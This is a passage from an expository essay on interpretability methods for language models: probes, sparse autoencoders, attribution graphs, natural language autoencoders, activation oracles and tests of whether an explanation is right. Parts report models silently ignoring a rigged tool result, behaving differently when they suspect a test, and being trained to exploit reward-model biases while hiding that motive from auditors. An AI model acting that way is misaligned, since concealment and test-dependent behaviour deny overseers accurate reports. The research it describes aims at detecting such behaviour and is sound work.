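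*Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models sometimes kept reasoning after a probe could detect the final answer. Stopping them early reduced the number of tokens by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

A probe can also succeed by memorising its examples. With 2,048 activations per example, it can almost always separate 2,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports on a probe for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The probe's AUC was 77%, which means it scored a random sycophantic answer higher than a random non-sycophantic one 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But the researchers tested the probe on its training examples, and they warn that the figure is probably too high.

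Even if a probe works on new examples, that does not show whether the model uses the information. A probe can also find only what the researcher thought to look for.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without any labels. It is a small network that turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

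f_i = max(0, e_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, e_i and b_i are the numbers that detect it, and d_i is its direction, a vector of length 1. The constant vector c is the starting point for every reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts all of these except the strengths, which follow from them, to minimise the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises the use of many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

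In the earlier example of three features in two numbers, the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) gave the same activations. Their sums are 2 and 5, so the penalty term makes the loss lower for (1, 1, 0), even when (2, 2, 1) is correct. The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low. For a single feature of true strength s, the loss (s − f)² + λf is smallest when the estimate f is s − λ/2. Some newer SAEs avoid this underestimation by keeping a limited number of the strongest features instead of using the penalty.

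Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the loss rewards features that people can understand. A person or another model has to name each feature afterwards by looking for what the texts that activate it have in common. The usual test of a name is whether it predicts how strongly the feature activates on other text. A name can pass this test by describing something that tends to accompany the real trigger, and then fail when the data change.

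Researchers may not always need the extra network. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons formed a set of features as sparse as an SAE's.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAE features help people predict what a model will do. The researchers collected odd behaviour from ordinary conversations and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread the definition of a function called randomNum. It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this type of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had caused the mistake.

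They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. On 1,294 such questions about Gemma, access to SAE features did not improve the AUC, which changed by −0.005. The features usually covered both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not whether one caused the other.

### Tracing how features affect an answer

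An attribution graph is meant to supply those causal links. Its nodes are features that were active on one prompt, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributed to other features or to the answer.

To build one, researchers often train a cross-layer transcoder, a replacement for the second step of every layer. It imitates the original outputs with sparse features, each of which reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The researchers run the prompt and hold the attention shares fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then roughly a product:

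effect of i on j = f_i × (d_i · e_j)

The first factor is the strength of feature i, and the second measures how well the direction feature i writes matches the direction feature j reads. The graph includes only the largest effects.

Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas through a "Texas" feature to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

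*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer case. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculator, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the attribution graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool.

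The graph describes the replacement, which may reach the same answers in a different way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step links and still matched the network's output. In the Dallas example, an error like this would produce a graph in which Dallas leads directly to Austin. Šekrst and Geld note that the Sacramento test gives some protection against this error, because the new answer came from the original model.

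A graph that holds the attention shares fixed also can't explain those shares. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that dozens of attention components can affect a single edge. Each graph covers only one prompt and takes a lot of human work to interpret.

### Translating activations into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's internal state in ordinary text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Chalnev independently developed a similar one.

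An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The software replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in this prompt with the activation h. The verbalizer then writes a text, z, of four or five short passages.

The second copy, the activation reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the text without seeing h. A final multiplication and addition turn its last vector into an estimate of h, written AR(z). Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the two:

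L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

E is the average over many activations and the texts the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1.

DSCRETE, an earlier system, also used a program to read that program's own data. The display code it borrowed usually crashed on invalid data. A trained verbalizer has no such safeguard and can produce a fluent but wrong description.

An unmodified copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense when given one, so the researchers began by training on example summaries. To get these, they cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would need to be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

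The main stage needs no summaries. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, with small changes to its weights that reduce its error. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its output is a series of separate word choices and the error doesn't change smoothly with them. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

For the publicly available NLAs, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start model keeps the text readable, which the reconstruction loss alone doesn't require. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into gibberish even as reconstruction improved.

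### What the description leaves out

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

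20 to 40% of the variance remains unexplained, and nobody knows what information it contains. A detail that decides the model's answer may account for very little of the variance, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that the text conveys 70% of the facts in an activation.

Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, took a maths problem about how many cans of soup one dollar buys and varied the price. They then compared the reconstructions from NLAs for three publicly available models with the average activation across all versions of the problem. The average was the more accurate estimate for all three models, so the NLAs' errors were larger than the differences made by changing the price. The reconstructions for Gemma still reflected some of those differences, but those for Qwen 2.5 seemed to reflect none.

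An NLA also reads only one layer at one token. The Claude NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated during training read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so they could miss information present only in earlier or later layers. The researchers add that NLAs can't currently show what algorithm a model follows, and that some information may be in a form a model can't put into words.

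Compute is a further limit. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. The verbalizer then generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's descriptions were related to what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote next. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

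The researchers edited this description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results, Δ. Then they added this difference to the model's activation at the line break:

h_new = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines made little sense. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for a different layer.

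The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in a hidden instruction that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

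Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the result supports only the weaker claim that this activation affects the choice of number. The activation could represent a belief, the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in each case. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers found that it didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

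### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

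The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. From these examples, the model had apparently learned to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues.

This is the most practical success in the paper, because it led the researchers to a cause they could check without the NLA. But they may not have needed the NLA to find it. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving them any activations, and asked each for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 named the faulty data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. A description decoded from the model's activations can still help an investigator choose which guess to check first.

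### Does the model suspect a test?

Developers test how a model behaves in dangerous situations, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Some models write that they suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected this without writing it.

They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and had another model grade the NLA's descriptions. If even one description referred to a test, they counted the whole conversation as "aware". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these results:

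| Conversations | Share in which NLA descriptions indicated awareness |
|---|---|
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real use of Claude.ai | Less than 1% |

In the coding test, the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers couldn't compare these figures with the truth. They checked instead whether the figures moved in the expected direction under three conditions:

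- They were higher for tests than for real use.
- They rose when the researchers pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way.
- They stayed the same or fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation would change in the same ways if it represented only how artificial a prompt looks, or only that the prompt is formatted like a benchmark.

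The percentages also depend on an arbitrary rule. If the grader wrongly flagged only one description in 1,000, about 5% of conversations would still look aware with a sample of 50. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA measure indicated suspicion of a test less often than Claude expressed it in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

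### Finding a hidden motive

In an auditing game, the correct answer is known in advance. For one such game, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One was that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover this motive, not just the odd behaviour it caused.

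Agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found an NLA description that mentioned "known reward model biases". SAEs didn't reliably help in any arrangement. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model bias in general.

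NLAs still raised agents' success rate when the agents could also search all of the training data. But when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

The NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the study. The researchers also used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

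### Wrong details, better themes

NLAs often produce false statements about the text the model is reading. In the rabbit example, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of these errors, which they call confabulations, stayed roughly flat throughout training.

NLAs' statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than the names they gave, and names were more reliable than quotations and other fine details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Removing a true statement usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular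 statement was true.

These patterns come from statements about the input, which anyone can check. A statement such as "the model is planning to deceive the user" has no text to check against, and it may be either more or less reliable than a statement about a theme.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the training goal, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, and a description can provide that without being right about what the activation does. Chalnev's version of the method supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

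The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which gives the text to a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbalizer. If some wording helps only the original reconstructor, that wording is part of a code.

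### Tests since May 2026

Hu and Greenblatt looked for unspoken reasoning. They made models answer competition maths problems immediately, with no written working, and examined the NLA's description just before the answer. These are the results for the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45:

| What the description contained | Gemma 3 27B, right answers | Gemma 3 27B, wrong answers | Llama 3.3 70B, right answers | Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers |
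|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, perhaps among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| A hint of how the model might have got there | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Even the hints may not be real traces of reasoning, because a verbalizer that could recover the problem from the activation might invent a plausible method. Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem alone, and the best of ten allowed the activation to be reconstructed as accurately as the real description did. But these models may do little reasoning in a single step, in which case an NLA would have little to decode.

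NLAs did no better than SAEs in Karvonen and colleagues' test of predictions about edited prompts. The AUC changed by −0.012. When an edit did change behaviour, the descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Three of the four researchers also worked on the original NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. An independent test by jaisood, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, similarly found that NLAs can mention an influence on a model without showing whether it changed the outcome.

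NLAs do better at finding hidden information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The NLAs' descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of positions, even though the verbalizers had been trained only on the original models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that NLAs work on lightly fine-tuned models with little loss of FVE.

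In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations therefore contained information that the model didn't give when asked. Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper.

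They also reduced the verbalizer's false statements by adding a short stage after normal training, in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded accurate statements and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm to most other abilities. When they did this throughout training instead, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague.

With more training, all the measured abilities improved at first, but descriptions of mathematical methods and historical periods later got worse while reconstruction kept improving. This is what we would expect if Šekrst and Geld are right, since facts that matter to an auditor can be of little use to the reconstructor.

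### Asking the activations a question

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. Unlike an NLA, it lets a researcher ask about something specific, but it can also draw on the question to produce a false answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that changing the wording of a question could shift an oracle's scores by ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, its response was a made-up story about memorable brand names. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle used the tokens immediately before a model's answer to predict whether that answer would be A or B. Its AUC was 0.55, close to chance.

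Hu and Greenblatt let an oracle read a model's activations for the text of maths problems, and it produced fluent, correct-looking solutions. It did so just as often when the model under study was badly wrong. The oracle had probably recovered the problem from the activations and worked out a solution itself, so its reasoning wasn't evidence of how the other model reasoned. Oracles also gave no improvement in Karvonen and colleagues' test.

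### Training networks that are easier to read

Researchers can also change the network instead of the tool used to decode it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small OpenAI models that learned to predict Python code with most of their weights at zero. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow.

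For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

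Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. For this task, a short account correctly predicted behaviour in new conditions, so it comes much closer to understanding than most NLA descriptions do.

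Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. At a fixed size, greater sparsity also makes a model worse at prediction. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have also trained sparse models to mirror ordinary ones, but the results so far are preliminary and cover only simple tasks.

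A small circuit may still be the wrong explanation. Drori reproduced the main results in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), but found evidence that the circuits don't match what the full models compute. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the rest of a network at its average values is an imperfect test.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing a task first. They deleted one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule for where the weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% of the non-zero weights in the OpenAI model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The rules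 describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

Other researchers have made only part of a network sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) concerns a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories, which limits how abstract its features can be. Draye and colleagues further trained a much larger existing model, OLMo-7B, to use as few attention links between tokens as possible. The model kept 0.44% of the links, and its prediction loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. In their experiments, the circuits for particular tasks needed up to 100 times fewer connections. Making only attention sparse reduces a model's ability far less than making all the weights sparse, but it simplifies only how information moves between tokens, and the neurons can still represent several features at once.

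## How can anyone tell whether a decoding is right?

Researchers could check recovered chats and weights against the originals, and hobbyists could check decompiled games byte for byte. An account of a model's reasoning usually has no original to compare with, so researchers judge it with tests. This works only if wrong accounts fail the tests, but they often pass several of the common ones.

### Two accounts of one calculation

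An explanation of how a network does something consists of the algorithm it follows and where in the network each step happens. Researchers often test both at once by swapping activations between two runs.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of digits, each digit 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the digits match in both pairs or in neither, and 0 otherwise. A researcher suspects that the network calculates B1 (1 if the first pair matches) and B2 (1 if the second pair matches), then outputs 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so the output is 0. The researcher then runs the network on 0, 0, 1, 1, where B2 is 1, and copies the activations that supposedly hold B2 from this run into the first. If the researcher's account is right, the first run's output changes to 1. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

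Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this task to show that two different accounts can fit the same system:

| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | B1: does the first pair match? | D1: does the first pair match? |
| Another variable | B2: does the second pair match? | D2: the final answer |
| Output | 1 if B1 and B2 are equal | A copy of D2 |

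Anyone can translate the second account into the first. B1 equals D1, and B2 is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 if they differ. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0, as it should be. The translation also covers experiments. Setting B2 to 1 in this run corresponds to setting D2 to 1, and both accounts predict an output of 1.

But the two accounts differ on what the first comparison does. In account 1, changing B1 alone changes the answer, while in account 2, changing D1 alone leaves the answer the same because the output only copies D2. The translation hides this difference because changing B1 alone corresponds to changing D1 and D2 together.

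An analyst could see which account of an ordinary program is right by changing one variable alone. But in a neural network, the researcher chooses which directions among the activations to treat as variables, so what counts as changing one variable depends on that choice.

Real networks have this problem too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Maxime Méloux and others that many algorithms can match the same network. Méloux's team studied networks small enough that they could try every candidate explanation, and they tested two approaches that researchers use. One is to find a part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour, then work out what it computes. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it fits. Both approaches gave many incompatible explanations that passed the same tests.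 Nobody can try every candidate in a large network, so a researcher who finds one good explanation doesn't know how many others would do as well.

Even if a network and an algorithm agree perfectly under every matching intervention, that does not establish where the network represents each variable, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026). *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the same algorithm can fit the same network in more than one way.

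### When the translation does the work

Sutter and colleagues proved a more drastic result. To swap a variable that is spread over many activations, researchers apply a translation φ to a layer's activations h. They replace the entries that stand for the variable with those from another run, which gives a new list z, and then translate back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(z)

Researchers usually choose a linear φ, which amounts to looking at the same activations along different axes. But the general definition of a match between a network and an algorithm does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, under these conditions:

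- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The activations in each layer identify the input exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues proved something close to this for language models.
- In each layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.

This is roughly because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated φ can contain an entry for every input. For each swap, a researcher could in principle build into φ the answer the algorithm would give and activations that make the rest of the network produce it. The swap then always gives the predicted output, but the algorithm is in φ, not in the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

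The proof shows that such a φ exists, but not that anyone could find it. The researchers therefore trained translations of different complexity on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences about two people. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", which should be followed by "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names in its one internal variable and uses that to choose between them.

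With a complex φ, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave a nearly perfect match before training began and at every stage afterward. With a linear φ, the match improved roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

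In a much smaller network trained on a version of the matching-pairs task, however, one of the three proposed algorithms scored about 50%, no better than guessing, with every kind of φ the researchers tried. They think even their most complex φ was too small. So in practice researchers can't yet match every algorithm to every network, but a high score after training a powerful φ is still poor evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

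### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had a similar argument about minds. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. The automaton in his example receives no input and alternates between two states, A and B. Chalmers sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

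Suppose someone watches a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. The observer labels its condition in each of the seven minutes, from s1 to s7, then defines A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6". By these definitions the rock has gone through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same trick works for any other automaton without input. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one, and Putnam concluded that minds can't consist of programs.

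Chalmers replies that the definitions fit only what happened in those seven minutes. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone from A to a physical state that the definitions don't label. A system that implements an automaton must go from A to B no matter how it got into A. It must also have physical states that correspond to the automaton states this run never reached.

But Chalmers shows that even this requirement is easy to meet. Suppose a system contains a clock, a part that reliably passes through a series of different states, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it has. Radioactive decay might serve as a clock, and marks on a rock can serve as a dial. With the dial at 1, the system passes through the states (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on, where the first number is the clock and the second the dial. An observer can label these as one run of the automaton,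 use dial setting 2 for a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and continue until the runs cover every state of the automaton. Every statement the automaton requires of the form "if it were in this state, it would go to that one" is then true of the system, even though the system only keeps time.

Both stages of this argument have parallels in explaining a network. An explanation can fit a recording of a network's activations just as labels can fit seven minutes of a rock's history. Interventions are supposed to rule out explanations that only fit the recording, as Chalmers's requirement rules out the plain rock. But the clock and dial example shows that freely chosen labels can still satisfy that requirement, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that they can also pass tests by intervention on a network.

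Chalmers eventually dealt with this by considering automata whose states have several parts and requiring a separate physical part for each. An observer can then no longer label the condition of the whole system at will. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* disputes Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. This dispute may matter for deciding which systems have minds, but it matters less for explaining a network, because an operator who wants to know when a chatbot will refuse a request needs to know what it would do in other circumstances.

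### Which translations to allow

The usual reply to both puzzles is that only some translations should count. Geiger and colleagues warn that if the rules are too loose, researchers will credit a system with representations it doesn't have. A system's representations depend partly on which algorithm it follows, so if an unrestricted translation φ let researchers find any algorithm in a system, it would also let them find any representation.

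The simplest restriction is to allow only linear translations, which have little room to contain an algorithm of their own. But networks seem to store some information in non-linear form, which a linear φ would miss. Even a linear φ may partly learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues suspect this happened in some of their tests, where the match was better than the model's own accuracy on the task. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow and advise researchers to decide case by case. Researchers who use probes had the same argument earlier and never settled it, since a complicated probe can also learn a task instead of finding information in the network.

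Geiger and colleagues suggest judging explanations by how well they generalise and predict. An explanation's length is also a useful test. If understanding requires an account much shorter than the full record, the account's length must include φ. A three-line algorithm is not a short explanation if matching it to the network takes a φ with thousands of adjustable numbers and no simple description.

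### Predicting new cases

Sutter and colleagues' results show that whether a decoding passes a test on new cases can depend on how those cases differ from the training examples. Their trained translations worked on sentences they had not seen during training, even in random networks, so they would have passed an ordinary test on new examples. But they failed when the test sentences also used new names. The proposed variable records only the order of the names, so it should work for any pair of people. Training had apparently fitted the translations to something about the particular names instead.

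A good test therefore changes whatever should not matter if the explanation is right. A wrong explanation can still pass if nobody thinks of the right change. The badly decompiled grid function passed all ten of its tests because none of them reached the last band.

### Comparing with random networks

A trained network should contain something that a network with random weights does not. If an interpretability method gives equally good results for both, those results can't be evidence of what training produced.

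Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other texts.

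For the larger models, these scores were often similar whether the weights were trained or random. The test could still produce low scores. In a control version, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a fresh set of random numbers, so the network had no consistent information about the text, and the scores fell close to chance.

The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about which words it received. Its features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in later layers, where the trained models' features responded to a wider range. A description such as "the word *Tuesday*" can be perfectly accurate for a feature of a random network, so a high score shows that a feature is easy to describe but doesn't show that the network learned it. The comparison reveals this weakness in the score, but it can't show which features of a trained model came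 from training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and made the SAE partly random. In some versions they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in others they fixed the numbers that detect each feature. They report these scores on four standard tests, where 1 is the best possible:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
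|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Describing features in words | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a chosen concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last test is an intervention, so causal tests don't automatically expose a poor set of features. However, in one version of the random SAE, training could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees, keeping its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more. Up to 36% of a direction's squared length could therefore come from training, which leaves room for real learning.

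### Building networks with known answers

Researchers can also test decoding methods on artificial data, where they know the true features, which are normally unknown. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding together known features, about 20 at a time from a set of 3,200. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, and counted how many of the true feature directions each one found.

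When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance, but one of those three found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features at a time, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, while the others found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

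A good reconstruction can therefore come from mostly wrong features. Researchers use the same measure for natural language autoencoders, whose scores are in a similar range. The artificial features pointed in random directions, but those of a real network may be related in ways that make them easier or harder to find.

*Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that supplies a known algorithm as well as known features. It compiles a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. A researcher can run an interpretability tool on those weights and compare its explanation with the program, much as Jonas and Kording used a chip whose design they knew. Researchers can also replace part of a trained model with a compiled part. If they have understood what the original part does, the model should keep working. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*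 (2024) addresses the reverse problem of recovering the program from compiled weights.

Tracr's compiled networks are unrealistic. Tracr can express only some kinds of program, its networks are inefficient, and its developers think nobody will ever compile a full language model with it. There is also no reason to expect training to produce the tidy layout that a compiler does. A tool that fails on a compiled network is probably faulty, but one that works there may still fail on a trained network.

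### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if everyone agreed on what the right explanation would look like, someone who knows every weight could still take too long to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, the type of network that makes up the second step of each layer in a language model.

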